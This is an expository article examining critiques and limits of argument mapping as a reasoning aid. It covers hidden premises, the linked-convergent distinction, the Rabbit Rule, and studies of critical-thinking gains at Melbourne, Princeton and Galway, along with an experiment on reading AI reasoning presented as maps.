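# Critiques and limits of argument mapping as a reasoning aid

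## What an argument map is and what it is said to do

An argument map is a diagram of the reasoning for and against a claim. Each box holds one claim, and arrows show which claims support or oppose others. The main conclusion is usually at the top. Teachers of critical thinking are the main users. Advocates say that drawing maps trains people to reason better and that a finished map makes an argument easier to check.

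Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, trace argument mapping to Richard Whately's *Elements of Logic* (1826) and to John Henry Wigmore, who charted legal evidence in the early twentieth century. Monroe Beardsley's 1950 textbook introduced numbered diagrams to logic teaching, and in the 1970s Stephen Thomas and Michael Scriven extended them to include unstated premises and objections. Maps had to be redrawn by hand, which was tedious, until dedicated software appeared in the 1990s.

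### Building a map

Tim van Gelder, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, developed one such program, Reason!Able, and built a first-year course around it. In *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, Twardy describes taking over that course as a newcomer from Monash University who had doubted its results. His main worked example is an editorial arguing that Australia should set up safe injecting rooms for heroin addicts because such rooms reduce deaths.

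The mapper puts the conclusion in the top box. The stated premise, that the rooms will cut the death rate among addicts, goes below it, with an arrow running up to the conclusion. The editorial gives no other premise, but a reader could accept that the rooms save lives and still reject them because of their other effects on society. So the mapper adds two hidden premises, which are claims the argument needs but its author does not state. The first is that Australia should cut addicts' death rate if it can do so without other significant social costs. The second is that the rooms will bring no such costs. Square brackets mark both as the mapper's additions.

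The claim about deaths needs support of its own. Experience abroad provides it, but only if Australia is relevantly like the countries concerned, which is another hidden premise. Twardy also puts a reason under the moral premise. With the wording shortened and one objection added, the map runs as follows:

- Australia should set up safe injecting rooms for heroin addicts, *because*
  - Injecting rooms will cut heroin addicts' death rate in Australia, *because*
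    - Injecting rooms cut heroin addicts' death rate in other countries.
    - [Australia is relevantly like those other countries.]
  - [Australia should cut heroin addicts' death rate if this brings no other significant social costs], *because*
    - [Australia should cut its overall death rate on the same condition.]
    - [Fewer deaths among heroin addicts would significantly cut the overall death rate.]
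  - [Injecting rooms will bring no other significant social costs.] *However,*
    - Injecting rooms draw drug dealers into the surrounding streets.
    - [More street dealing is a significant social cost.]

The objection is invented, but its place in the map follows from Twardy's discussion. The whole case depends on the premise about social costs, and nothing in his map supports that premise. If the objection succeeds, the map contains no good reason for the conclusion, even if the evidence from other countries is sound.

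### Co-premises and separate reasons

The three claims directly under the conclusion are co-premises, meaning that they support it only together, so the reason fails if any one of them fails. Separate reasons each support a conclusion on their own. Twardy's example is "Socrates is mortal because Socrates is human", which needs the hidden premise that all humans are mortal. A correct map puts the two premises under a single arrow. A student who gives each its own arrow is claiming that each would support the conclusion even if the other were false. That is wrong, because Socrates' being human is no reason to think he is mortal unless humans are mortal. Someone who refuted one premise on the faulty map would think the other still supported the conclusion.

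The opposite mistake, grouping separate reasons together, also causes problems. Davies and colleagues imagine someone who wants a holiday in Rome because the city is beautiful, and also because the trip would allow a visit to relatives, which is overdue. The claims that the trip would allow a visit and that a visit is overdue together form one reason, while the city's beauty is a separate reason. If a map put all three claims under one arrow, a quarrel with the relatives would wrongly count against the city's beauty as a reason to go.

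Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, give the working rule that two claims are co-premises, parts of a single reason, when both must be plausible for either to support the conclusion. Twardy found that confusing co-premises with separate reasons was the most common error in his class, even though his university admits only very strong students.

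Some of the difficulty may lie in the distinction between linked and convergent premises itself. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, accepts that the distinction is intuitively clear but denies that it can be defined by whether a reason survives the loss of a premise. He adds a false and idle premise, that Mars is an asteroid, to a sound argument about life on Mars. The premises still work together, but removing the false one changes nothing. A mapper can answer that a finished map should contain no idle premises, which is Twardy's standard. Hitchcock's other objection is harder to answer. To find out whether a reason survives the loss of a premise, one must already have evaluated the argument, but evaluation was supposed to come after the drawing. He also thinks that in some cases there may be no fact of the matter about whether premises are linked. The Socrates example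 avoids this problem, but two careful people could map a policy argument with many loosely related considerations differently without either being mistaken.

### The Rabbit Rule and Holding Hands

Students learn two mechanical checks for finding hidden premises, both devised by Neil Thomason at Melbourne. The Rabbit Rule requires every meaningful term in the conclusion to appear in each reason. Reasoning Lab's *Tutorial 2* explains that the name comes from the conjuror's hat, because a rabbit can't come out unless someone put it in. Holding Hands requires every meaningful term in a premise to appear in another premise of the same reason or in the conclusion.

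The checks identify much of what the bare editorial leaves unstated. "Should" appears in the conclusion but not in the stated premise, which only predicts what the rooms will do, so the argument fails the Rabbit Rule. "Death rate" appears only in the premise, so the argument also fails Holding Hands. The moral premise repairs both faults but introduces "other significant social costs", a phrase that appears nowhere else, so a third premise is needed. One level down, "Australia" is missing from the evidence and "other countries" appears only there. Adding the premise that Australia is relevantly like those countries fixes both problems.

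This gives a student a definite claim to question. The University of Melbourne's *Workshop 2 Slides* (2023) use the argument that schools should ban uniforms because uniforms are expensive. The check reveals the premise that we should ban expensive things, which few people would accept as stated. The checks compare words rather than meanings, so a bad argument can pass both. They are also easier to recite than to use. Twardy's students knew the Rabbit Rule by heart but still broke it on most maps in the first half of the semester, usually by omitting the premise on which the argument most depended. He suspected that they were supplying the missing premise mentally without noticing.

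### Training and use

Van Gelder's slogan for his later program, Rationale, was that it makes people smarter. That can mean that a course of mapping improves students' general reasoning, including on tasks done without maps, or that a map helps someone deal with the argument it depicts. Van Gelder (2007), in *Rationale why does it work usability*, separated these as educational and professional uses, and compared learning on the software to learning to windsurf. He noted one difference, which is that a windsurfer always needs a board but a reasoner can use the skill without the software. The training claim needs evidence that the skill does carry over in this way.

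Either claim could be true without the other. *Guided Sensemaking* (2026) borrows a distinction from the scientist David Krakauer between tools that teach users a skill they keep and tools that do the job without teaching it. A map could be the second kind, helping people while they use it but leaving them no better at reasoning afterwards. Mapping could also be good training but take more time than any working lawyer has.

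The studies divide in the same way. Cullen and colleagues tested first-year students at Princeton before and after a mapping seminar, using logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Because they studied training, their result is not evidence that giving a reader a map of an unfamiliar argument would help.

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the use of argument maps by randomly assigning 204 people to verbal or visual puzzles, with an AI's reasoning shown either as a map or as organized text with the same content. Participants answered, read the reasoning and could then change their answer. The reasoning led to a wrong answer on a third of the puzzles. On hard verbal puzzles, map readers followed the faulty reasoning less often than text readers, by about 20 percentage points. The format made no reliable difference on easy verbal puzzles,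 and on visual pattern puzzles map readers corrected fewer of the AI's errors than text readers did. Wang and colleagues did not test whether anyone reasoned better without the maps afterward, so the results are not evidence for or against mapping courses.

### Three proposed mechanisms

Van Gelder has offered three explanations, which he sees as overlapping, of why mapping software might improve reasoning. One is that it makes reasoning easier to handle. Prose can signal structure only through words such as "therefore", sentence order and paragraph breaks, while a map can also use colour, shape, lines and position. This claim is about trained users, since maps can be hard for beginners.

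Argument maps are also said to compensate for limited memory. In *Rationale why does it work complementation*, van Gelder (2007) argued that real arguments have far more parts than anyone can keep in mind, and that most people struggle to play even noughts and crosses without paper. A map stores the parts, and a reader who knows its colour code can see whether a claim is a reason or an objection before reading it.

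In *Rationale why does it work semi formality* (2007), van Gelder placed mapping between everyday prose and formal logic. The mapper has to write each claim as a full sentence, remove irrelevant material, identify the main point and state the assumptions, but does not have to translate anything into symbols. He called this middle ground a "sweet spot" and admitted that nobody knew exactly where it was.

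Wang and colleagues' results only partly fit these ideas. Maps helped only on hard verbal puzzles, which is roughly what the memory explanation predicts. But on the verbal puzzles, map readers reported more effort than text readers and rated their format as less usable. Van Gelder could reply that the map readers had only a short tutorial, and the study does not show how practised mappers would have done.

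The first explanation applied to training from the start. Van Gelder argued in 2007 that easier handling lets students practise more, and better, than traditional techniques allow. The memory explanation was originally about reasoning while using the software. In *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, van Gelder (2015) suggested that all three explanations might apply to learning as well as performance, but conceded that there was little research on the causes. The memory explanation does not automatically extend to learning, because an external memory is no obvious help to someone who no longer has it. He also suggested that working with maps builds mental templates of how arguments fit together, which bears more directly on training.

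### How studies measure a gain

Most evidence on mapping courses comes from pre-test/post-test studies, in which the same students take a test before and after the course. *Reason! Project Studies, 1999-2002* (Donohue, van Gelder and colleagues, 2002) reports one such study of Twardy's class, in which 117 students took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, a multiple-choice test of 34 questions, in the first and last weeks of a 12-week semester. The average score rose from 18.85 to 22.10, a gain of 3.25 questions.

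Whether that is a lot depends on how widely scores vary. The standard deviation measures this spread: on a bell-shaped curve, about 68 per cent of scores fall within one standard deviation of the average. Here it was 4.54 at the start, and the effect size is the gain divided by it:

3.25 ÷ 4.54 ≈ 0.72

If the scores followed a bell curve, a student who started in the middle of the class and made the average gain would finish with a higher score than about three-quarters of the class had at the start. Because the gain is measured in standard deviations rather than questions, researchers can compare results from different tests. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

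The project sensibly used two versions of the test, and students who began with one finished with the other. The better of a student's two scores counted for 5 per cent of the grade, to encourage equal effort both times. As van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming (2004) pointed out in *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning*, the questions also look quite unlike mapping exercises, so teaching to the test is a poor explanation for the gain. But only 117 of the 146 enrolled students completed both tests. More seriously, the class had no control group. Some of the 3.25-question gain may come from a first semester at university, from familiarity with the test, or from twelve weeks of any decent teaching.

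A control group removes part of this doubt. Cullen and colleagues compared 105 seminar students with 56 others at Princeton, many of whom had wanted a place in the seminar. The seminar students gained 2.6 questions and the others 0.48, a difference of about 2.1. The published effect size for that difference, 0.71, is not directly comparable to Twardy's 0.72, because Twardy's figure includes whatever his students would have gained anyway. The two also seem to be calculated differently. The 0.71 appears to come from dividing by the spread of the gains, about 2.9 questions. Dividing by the spread of the initial scores, 4.1 questions, as in Twardy's case, gives about 0.5.

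The Princeton controls also had no training in argument analysis, while the seminar students spent more than five hours a week on problem sets and received detailed feedback. The comparison therefore tests the seminar as a whole. To isolate the effect of the diagrams, researchers need two groups that spend the same time analysing arguments and get the same feedback, with only one group drawing maps.

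## Whether the maps or the practice produce the gains

The most favourable evidence for mapping courses comes from 26 pre-test/post-test studies that van Gelder had collected by 2015, many of them unpublished. They covered one-semester courses in Australia, Europe and the United States, and the average gain, weighted by study size, was about 0.7 standard deviations. He compared this with average gains of 0.11 for a semester at university without a critical thinking course and 0.34 for college teaching of critical thinking in general, the latter from a review of 117 studies. On these figures, mapping courses produce about twice the gain of critical thinking teaching in general.

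Van Gelder classed 15 of the 26 as high-intensity, and their average was 0.85. To qualify, a course needed mapping as its main activity, plenty of homework, and instructors who were themselves good at mapping. The high average may therefore not be a dose effect, in which more mapping brings more improvement, because homework and skilled teachers would help students even in a course without diagrams.

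He acknowledged in 2015 that nobody had run a large randomized trial comparing a mapping course with a matched course without maps. Random assignment is difficult at universities, and it is hard to keep two versions of a course equal in content and student motivation. He also accepted that some other kind of course might work just as well.

### Courses built on other kinds of practice

Without such a trial, the next best evidence comes from courses that gave students a lot of practice of another kind. Hitchcock (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Computer-Assisted Instruction in Critical Thinking*, reported on one he taught at McMaster University in Canada to 402 students in a single lecture class, with no tutorials or written work. Students practised on software that set multiple-choice exercises and gave hints after wrong answers. They could drag sentences into ready-made diagrams but not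 draw their own. Hitchcock compared the 278 students who took both tests with classes elsewhere that had taken the same California test.

| Course | Main form of practice | Length | Average starting score (of 34) | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, 2000–2002 | Mapping software and written assignments | One semester | 18.1 to 19.5 | 0.73 to 0.89 |
| McMaster, 2001 | Multiple-choice exercises on software | One semester | 17.0 | 0.49 |
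| Baker, 1996–2002 | Argumentative essays | Two semesters | 14.5 to 16.2 | 0.46 to 0.75 |
| California State, Fullerton, 1990 | Traditional critical thinking courses | One semester | 15.9 | 0.32 |
| Monash, 2001 | Six weeks of philosophy, six of traditional critical thinking | One semester | 19.1 | 0.28 |

Melbourne's students gained more than McMaster's, but the difference is smaller than it appears in the table. First-year students improve more than older ones whatever they study, and the Melbourne students were in their first year, while nearly all of Hitchcock's McMaster students were not. Hitchcock put the expected gain per semester at 0.17 for first-years and 0.05 for the rest. Subtracting those figures leaves a gain of 0.56 to 0.72 for Melbourne and about 0.44 for McMaster.

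The remaining gap has several possible causes. Melbourne students handed in written work and McMaster students did not, and Hitchcock tentatively suggested that software works best alongside graded writing. He also noticed that among the critical thinking classes at Fullerton, McMaster and Melbourne, those with higher starting scores gained more, so the Melbourne students may have been more able. Ability can't fully explain the gap, though, because the Monash students started as high as Melbourne's and gained only 0.28, although they had just six weeks of critical thinking. Donohue and colleagues also reported that within the Melbourne classes, students with low starting scores tended to gain more than students with high ones, though chance errors in the first test would produce some of that pattern anyway.

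Baker's results are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the maps produce the gains. One year's class gained 0.75 through essays, about as much as Twardy's class gained through maps. However, the gain took two semesters, and it may have been inflated because only the final test counted towards the students' grades.

### Van Gelder's reply about practice

Other teachers who tried the Melbourne method often got smaller gains. In a 2006 blog post, van Gelder replied that these weak results were predictable because most of the teachers had kept the maps but cut the practice. He described his method as lots of practice, done with mapping software, and considered the practice more important. Twardy guessed that the maps matter more. He suspected, though he added "I could be wrong", that a traditional class with the same amount of practice and the same careful structure would still gain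 less, because maps force students to attend to the structure of an argument and prose does not.

The reply is fair as a defence of the Melbourne results, because a version with most of the training removed is a poor test of a training method. But students who map a little would also gain a little if the gains came entirely from practice.

The Melbourne group tried to measure practice in 2002 by having the software log students' activity. Donohue and colleagues picked out about 50 students whose logs they trusted. These students averaged 9.3 hours in the software, and estimated that they had spent about 21 hours on homework for the first three of the course's four modules. The correlation between software hours and gain was 0.32, so differences in hours account for about a tenth of the variation in gains. The students' own estimates of their practice barely correlated with gain.

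When the students are divided into quarters by hours in the software, their gains do not rise steadily with use. The heaviest users, at about 17 hours, gained 6.4 questions, and the lightest, at about 3 hours, gained 3.2, but the next-lightest quarter, at about 7 hours, gained only 1.6. Donohue and colleagues suspected that faulty logging hid a stronger relationship, which is plausible. Even a perfect correlation would not help to choose between van Gelder's guess and Twardy's, because students were both practicing and mapping during every logged hour.

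### A matched comparison at Galway

A trial can separate the effect of the maps from the effect of practice by giving students who map and students who don't the same practice. *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* (Dwyer, 2011) describes a trial at the National University of Ireland, Galway, that came close to this. Psychology students took a 12-hour critical thinking course over six weeks. One group analysed arguments by mapping them, and the other by writing hierarchical outlines, which are indented lists much like the text version of the injecting-rooms map above. Both groups heard the same recorded lectures and did the same exercises, which filled about three-quarters of class time. Each of the two classroom assistants supervised one mapping class and one outlining class.

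Dwyer had hoped for about 300 volunteers but got 101, so he randomly divided all of them between mapping and outlining. He then recruited 33 untrained controls from students who had wanted the course but could not fit it into their timetables. Only the comparison between mapping and outlining is therefore randomized. This is easy to miss in the published version, *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011), because its abstract describes 81 students allocated to three groups. Of the 134 students who took the first test, 81 finished.

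At the end, the mapping group scored 51 per cent on the California test, the outlining group 50 per cent and the controls 43 per cent. Once Dwyer adjusted for starting scores, the three groups' overall scores did not differ reliably. On the questions about analysing arguments, the outliners scored 72 per cent, the mappers 67 and the controls 58. Both trained groups beat the controls on inductive reasoning. The mappers and the outliners did not differ reliably on any part of the test.

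Van Gelder could rightly object that 12 hours with little feedback is the kind of diluted version he complained about. Dwyer had deliberately kept feedback to a minimum because he doubted that two assistants could give equally good feedback to every class. He later considered this a weakness and pointed to a 2009 study by Butchart and colleagues. Both groups in that study drew maps, but students gained 0.45 when the mapping software told them whether each answer was right and 0.22 when it didn't, so the maps cannot explain the difference.

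Yet van Gelder also claimed in 2006 that mapping gives better results than other methods for the same amount of practice. The Galway trial tested this claim directly and neither supported nor refuted it. Dwyer had calculated that he needed about 40 students in each group to detect a medium-sized effect, so with 81 across three groups he could easily have missed one. The trial compared maps with outlines, which also show which claims support which, but use indentation instead of boxes and arrows. If making structure explicit is what helps students, maps and outlines should do about equally well, and both might still beat ordinary prose.

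### The teacher

Van Gelder taught the Melbourne course until 2002. Enthusiastic inventors often get results that nobody else can repeat, which Twardy called the founder effect. Twardy suspected this was happening at Melbourne, and van Gelder also wanted to find out, so Twardy took over the lectures. He was an inexperienced teacher and, by his own account, taught the first half of the semester poorly. His class gained 0.72, compared with an average of about 0.8 under van Gelder.

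So the gains probably didn't depend on van Gelder's lecturing. He did teach two of the nine weekly tutorial groups, but those two groups probably don't account for the result. Suppose the groups were of equal size and students in the other seven gained only 0.3 standard deviations, about what first-year philosophy students at Monash gained in a semester. For the class to average 0.72, van Gelder's own students would have had to gain about 2.2 standard deviations, or ten questions out of 34. No class in Hitchcock's table gained even half as much.

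An earlier comparison points the same way. In the first semester of 1999, van Gelder taught the course by traditional methods, and his students gained 0.02 on a different test, the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal. In the second semester he used a prototype of the mapping software, and a new set of students gained 0.39, so his teaching alone was clearly not enough to produce the larger gain.

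Neither comparison separates the maps from the rest of the method. Twardy kept the software and the heavy emphasis on practice. He also arranged for marked homework to be returned within three days, because the previous year's students had complained of too little feedback, and the faster feedback may have helped his result. A teacher who adopted only the diagrams would be using a different method.

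### Transfer to other tasks

A mapping course is more useful if it produces transfer, which means better reasoning without maps on tasks unlike the training. The Princeton study is the best evidence that mapping courses can do this, because the law school questions looked nothing like the seminar's problem sets. Cullen and colleagues could not assign students to the seminar at random, and the seminar students started about 1.5 questions behind the controls. Low scorers tended to improve more, and adjusting for starting scores reduced the seminar's advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5, which is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

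They also compared essays by 15 seminar students with essays by 44 students from an ordinary philosophy lecture course, written on the same topics after the same readings. A marker who did not know who had written each essay scored them on nine-point scales. The seminar students averaged 7.5 for understanding the arguments, against 5.8 for the others, and were about 1.4 points ahead on both structure and accuracy. The overall difference was 0.87 standard deviations. Essays are a more realistic test of what a university wants from its students, but this comparison was less well controlled. There were no essays from before the course, so the seminar group may have been better writers to begin with. Many seminar students also said they used maps in their other coursework, and if some mapped the arguments before writing these essays, the scores partly measure what people can do with maps.

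Cullen and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not separate the effect of the diagrams on students' improvement from that of the intensive teaching. The seminar was designed to give students at least ten hours of practice a week, including class time, or about 120 hours over 12 weeks. That is far more than the practice time logged or estimated at Melbourne, and ten times the length of the whole Galway course.

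They described laboratory experiments meant to isolate the effect of the diagrams by teaching beginners argument analysis with either prose examples or diagrams. Everyone then answers questions about the structure of short texts. The diagram group can look at maps of those texts while answering, and the prose group gets matching verbal descriptions. This design would control for practice, but it doesn't test transfer, because any advantage might come from having a map to look at rather than from better training.

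### Faults in the tests

The apparent size of the benefit can depend heavily on the test used. Cullen and colleagues cited 2013 work in which students took both the California test and the law school questions, and gained only a third as much on the latter. If that ratio held for all the studies in van Gelder's average, that average would fall from 0.7 to about 0.23.

Cullen and colleagues were suspicious of the California test, which has several problems. Its two versions are not equally difficult, and some questions appear in both with only trivial changes. Hitchcock judged that six of the 34 questions do not have exactly one correct answer. He also found no question on whether to trust a witness or an expert, a judgment that most specialists would consider central to critical thinking. Part of the evidence that the test is valid is that scores rise after critical thinking courses, so using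 the test to show that such courses work is somewhat circular.

None of this explains why a bad test would exaggerate gains instead of just making them noisier. The California questions may be closer to what mapping courses teach. Hitchcock's data are weak evidence against that, because his McMaster students improved about as much on skills the course had not covered as on skills it had, though only two questions clearly tested uncovered skills.

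Written tests avoid some of these problems, but markers can disagree about the scores. The Melbourne group had two independent experts each mark the answers that 62 students wrote before and after the 2000 course, without telling them which were which. Both experts found improvement, but on a scale of 0 to 5, one found an average gain of 0.52 points and the other found 1.09, about twice as much.

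### How long the gains last

Evidence on lasting effects is limited. Donohue and colleagues retested 20 students from the 2001 Melbourne course more than nine months after it ended. Their average score had risen from 19.3 to 23.7 during the course and was still 23.7 at the retest. But these students were volunteers from a class of well over a hundred, and there was no control group, so the effect of another nine months of university is unknown.

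A course built around a handful of reasoning strategies rather than mapping has now produced a stronger result. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical thinking classes can reduce common biases*, tested students for four errors: sticking with a bad choice because of money already spent, inferring causes from correlations, ignoring the tendency of extreme results to be followed by ordinary ones, and overlooking better alternatives. The class reduced these errors by more than 0.80 standard deviations, and the effects lasted at least 16 months. Large and lasting improvements evidently do not require a mapping course. The comparison is loose, because advocates of mapping claim to improve reasoning in general, whereas Bishop and colleagues measured four particular errors. Learning & the Brain, in a blog post for teachers titled *Thinking Critically About Critical Thinking*, doubts that students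 who do well in such a course go on to think critically in real life. The Melbourne retest did not measure this for mapping, since it used the same kind of multiple-choice questions as before.

### Maps as a medium for teaching

Eva van der Brugge, who helped teach the Princeton seminar, reviewed new evidence from a 2011–2012 Melbourne project that combined mapping with other proven teaching techniques and got mixed results. Van der Brugge concluded in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking* (2018) that mapping has the clearest case of any method for teaching critical thinking, but that it probably succeeds as a "mediator in pedagogy". On this view, a map helps mainly because it gives the teacher and student something definite to work on together.

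A more recent review fits that idea. Fairleigh Dickinson University (2026) announced a meta-analysis of 14 studies of argument visualization tools in higher education, published that May by Jeeho Ryoo and three colleagues. They found improvements in critical thinking and academic writing, most of all among students working in a second language. The improvements were greatest when teachers combined the tools with focused, step-by-step instruction, and smaller when they used the tools throughout an entire course. That is hard to reconcile with van Gelder's finding that gains rise with intensity, although these tools are a broader category than his software. The announcement gives no effect sizes and does not describe the comparison groups, so readers cannot tell from it how much the tools added to the instruction.

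Twardy gives a good example of how a map can help a teacher. His third-year students were mapping a chapter about a 1930 experiment in which a researcher and two Chinese friends visited about 250 hotels and restaurants in the American South. All but one served them. Six months later the researcher wrote to ask whether each place would accept Chinese customers, and almost all of the roughly 130 replies said no. The chapter used this as evidence for a theory that people often act against their stated beliefs. Most of the students drew the arrow backwards, with the theory as a reason to believe the results, because they had taken "reason" to mean "explanation". Once Twardy pointed this out, most of them stopped within a map or two. The same confusion could have gone unnoticed in an essay, since "because" can introduce either a reason to believe something or an explanation of it.

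If van der Brugge is right, comparisons that match practice may underestimate the benefit of mapping. Maps may let a teacher find mistakes faster and so give more and better feedback in the same time, but these comparisons give both groups the same feedback. Matching the teacher's hours instead would include this advantage. The Galway trial used recorded lectures and minimal feedback, so the advantage had almost no chance to appear.

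## Whether maps expose errors and show how strong an argument is

Twardy could see that his students' arrow was backwards because he already knew which way it should run. Most people who check an argument with a map have no teacher to ask, and one objection is that the map then only restates what its maker already thought. The objection has three premises:

1. A map contains only what its maker puts into it.
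2. The maker chooses the links, the direction of the arrows and the hidden premises.
3. A misreading comes out in the same neat boxes as a sound reading.

The conclusion is that a map gives its reader no sign of whether the maker understood the argument.

Someone can summarise an argument in prose without deciding how its claims fit together, but mapping it requires that decision. Twardy thought he knew Hume's argument against necessary connection between cause and effect, but he had never asked whether it was a chain of reasons or several parallel ones. When he mapped part of it, he found that it was mostly a chain, so one bad step would undermine it. The map also showed that Hume's case relies heavily on the premise that whatever we can conceive is possible.

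Other people can then check those decisions. Twardy's students mapped a short letter to a newspaper about an academic who thought Shakespeare was Italian because he set almost half his plays in Italy. The letter asked whether Isaac Asimov, who set almost all his novels in outer space, was a Martian. The students disagreed widely, even about the letter's conclusion. Essays could have hidden that disagreement, but it is obvious when two maps have different claims in the top box. However, a student who draws a bad map may have understood the argument better than the map suggests. Twardy suspected this was true of many of his students, because mapping was new to them.

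### Two errors that test the reply

Twardy's favourite counterexample to the mechanical checks is an argument that a crust of bread is better than a steak. Its premises are that nothing is better than a steak and that a crust of bread is better than nothing. Every important term in the conclusion appears in the premises, and the premises share the word "nothing", so the argument passes both the Rabbit Rule and Holding Hands. But "nothing" means "no food" in the first premise and "having no food at all" in the second.

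If a mapper rewrites the second premise as "a crust of bread is better than going hungry", the argument fails Holding Hands, because "going hungry" appears nowhere else. But a mapper who rewrites it that way has already noticed the trick without the rule's help. Twardy accepted that mechanical checks can't detect errors of meaning, and recommended showing students such examples in class. A map that gives "Socrates is mortal" as the reason why Socrates is mortal also passes the checks.

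Maps did better at exposing the mistake of students who offered a theory as a reason to believe its own evidence, because these students had to draw the arrow in one direction and Twardy could see it was wrong. However, most of the class had made the same mistake, so students who compared maps would mostly have found that they agreed. The reply that others can check a map therefore works only if some of them think differently from its maker.

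Psychological research gives some support to this point. *Natural born arguers*, a review written for educators, discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Only about 15 per cent of people correctly answer that the ball costs 5 cents, and most say 10 cents. According to the review, people reasoning alone look for reasons that support their first answer, a tendency called myside bias, and accept weak ones. Paying them for correct answers doesn't help, but group discussion does under the right conditions. Many people see at once why 5 cents is right when someone gives them the argument.

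A map of the mistaken reasoning would need the hidden premise that the bat costs $1. Once that premise is written down, anyone can compare it with the puzzle and see that it is false. But a solver who has misread the puzzle may add it without hesitation, and the person most likely to question it is someone who got a different answer. The review's evidence is a good reason to have someone else check a map, but it doesn't show that the map makes checking easier, because the research was about reasoning in general.

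### Errors that move into hidden premises

Adding a hidden premise can also move an error from an inference to a premise. For example, it is a bad inference that Shakespeare was Italian because he set almost half his plays in Italy. To satisfy the Rabbit Rule and Holding Hands, a mapper might add the premise that anyone who sets almost half their plays in Italy is Italian. This makes the argument valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, but the new premise is false.

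*The Problem of Missing Premises* points out that any argument can be made valid by adding a premise. "If these premises are true, then so is the conclusion" is always enough. A mapper who repairs every argument this way will never find a bad inference and can criticise only the premises.

The move can still be useful, because a false generalisation is easy to refute. The joke about Asimov is a counterexample to the premise about playwrights. But the academic may have meant only that the settings are some evidence of an Italian origin, and the counterexample doesn't refute that. *The Problem of Missing Premises* describes the difficulty well. The bare "if these premises, then this conclusion" is faithful to the author but only repeats the inference, so it gives a critic nothing new to examine. A generalisation gives the critic something to examine, but it may commit the author to far more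 than they meant.

Twardy found that students usually made hidden premises too strong. When his third-year class mapped arguments about cognitive bias, they often supplied the premise "People see what they expect." The author had written this at one point, and it made the map work, but taken literally it describes delusion. Twardy preferred a premise about people interpreting ambiguous evidence in favour of their own position, which needs a more complicated map. Someone who refutes the simple version has refuted a position the author doesn't hold. A mapper who charitably improves an argument may likewise credit the author with one they never made. Brackets or dashed borders at least show readers which premises the mapper supplied, so they know which ones to check.

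A stricter procedure, proposed by Hitchcock, would prevent some of these mistakes. *Reconstructive Deductivism and Its Misapplication* (Xie, 2020) describes it. The analyst first asks whether the argument is already valid, whether it should meet some looser standard, as an argument from a sample does, and whether it is an obvious non sequitur. The analyst adds a premise only if all three answers are no, and it must be possible to argue for or against that premise independently of the conclusion. Under this procedure, the Shakespeare argument would probably count as weak evidence or a non sequitur, and nobody would need to invent a law about playwrights. Xie doubts that even this version suits ordinary arguments, but it would still be better than the mechanical checks, which require the missing words whether or not adding them is justified.

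### Whether map readers catch more errors

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether maps expose errors, because their map and text gave readers the same reasoning. Across all the verbal puzzles, map readers followed the AI's wrong answers 14 percentage points less often than text readers and corrected them 13 points more often. The benefit appeared only on hard puzzles, where map readers corrected wrong answers 18 points more often. But each participant saw only one easy puzzle with faulty reasoning, compared with four hard ones, so the study could easily have missed a benefit on easy puzzles.

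On the visual puzzles, which involved finding the rule behind a grid of shapes, map readers corrected the AI's errors less often, by 23 percentage points, and rejected its correct reasoning more often, by 19 points. Maps were worse on both easy and hard visual puzzles.

The kind of error may explain part of the difference. When Wang and colleagues examined samples of the AI's faulty reasoning, wrong inferences from correct evidence were most common in the verbal puzzles, while false claims were especially common in the visual ones. A map shows the links between claims, so it could well help a reader notice a bad inference, but the reader has to look at the picture to catch a false claim about it. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the maps were too far removed from the images.

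People also gave higher ratings to the format that helped them less. On verbal puzzles, map readers were less satisfied than text readers and thought they had learned less. On visual puzzles, map readers were more satisfied, found the reasoning more helpful, and spent about 28 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 37 for text readers. Each participant saw only one format, so nobody chose between them, but a reader's feeling that a map has clarified the reasoning is still poor evidence that it has.

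On verbal puzzles, maps seemed to help mainly people who enjoy thinking hard. Across the experiment, maps made these people less likely to accept wrong answers but also more likely to reject right ones, so they may partly have become more suspicious in general.

The results support only the claim that maps can help people find faulty inferences in hard verbal problems. Every puzzle had a known answer, unlike most policy disputes. Participants read maps made by an AI, so the experiment didn't test whether drawing a map forces its maker to think. But the text version had headings and bullet points, and maps might have a larger advantage over ordinary prose.

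### How strong the argument is

Even a map with no errors usually leaves out how much each reason should count. One remedy is to write the uncertainty into the boxes. Xie discusses the argument that Lithuania will leave the Soviet Union, so its economy will probably decline. The philosopher Leo Groarke would add the premise that if Lithuania leaves, its economy will probably decline. Xie objects that this confuses an uncertain conclusion with uncertain support for a conclusion. Another problem is practical, since "probably" doesn't show how to combine several reasons.

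Suppose two newspapers, the *Gazette* and the *Courier*, report that a company is about to be sold. An objection is that the company has just started hiring for a five-year project. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by dividing its probability if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Say each report is four times as likely if a sale is coming, and the hiring is eight times as likely if it isn't. Starting from even odds, the reader multiplies by four for each report and divides by eight for the hiring.

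| | *Courier* investigated independently | *Courier* copied the *Gazette* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds of a sale | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| After the *Gazette* report | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| After the *Courier* report | 16 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| After the objection | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Probability of a sale | 67% | 33% |

If the *Courier* copied the story, it would have printed it whether or not a sale was coming, so its report adds no evidence. A reader who knows the story was copied should think the sale unlikely, while one who knows the reports are independent should think it likely. The map looks the same in both cases, with two reasons and an objection under one claim.

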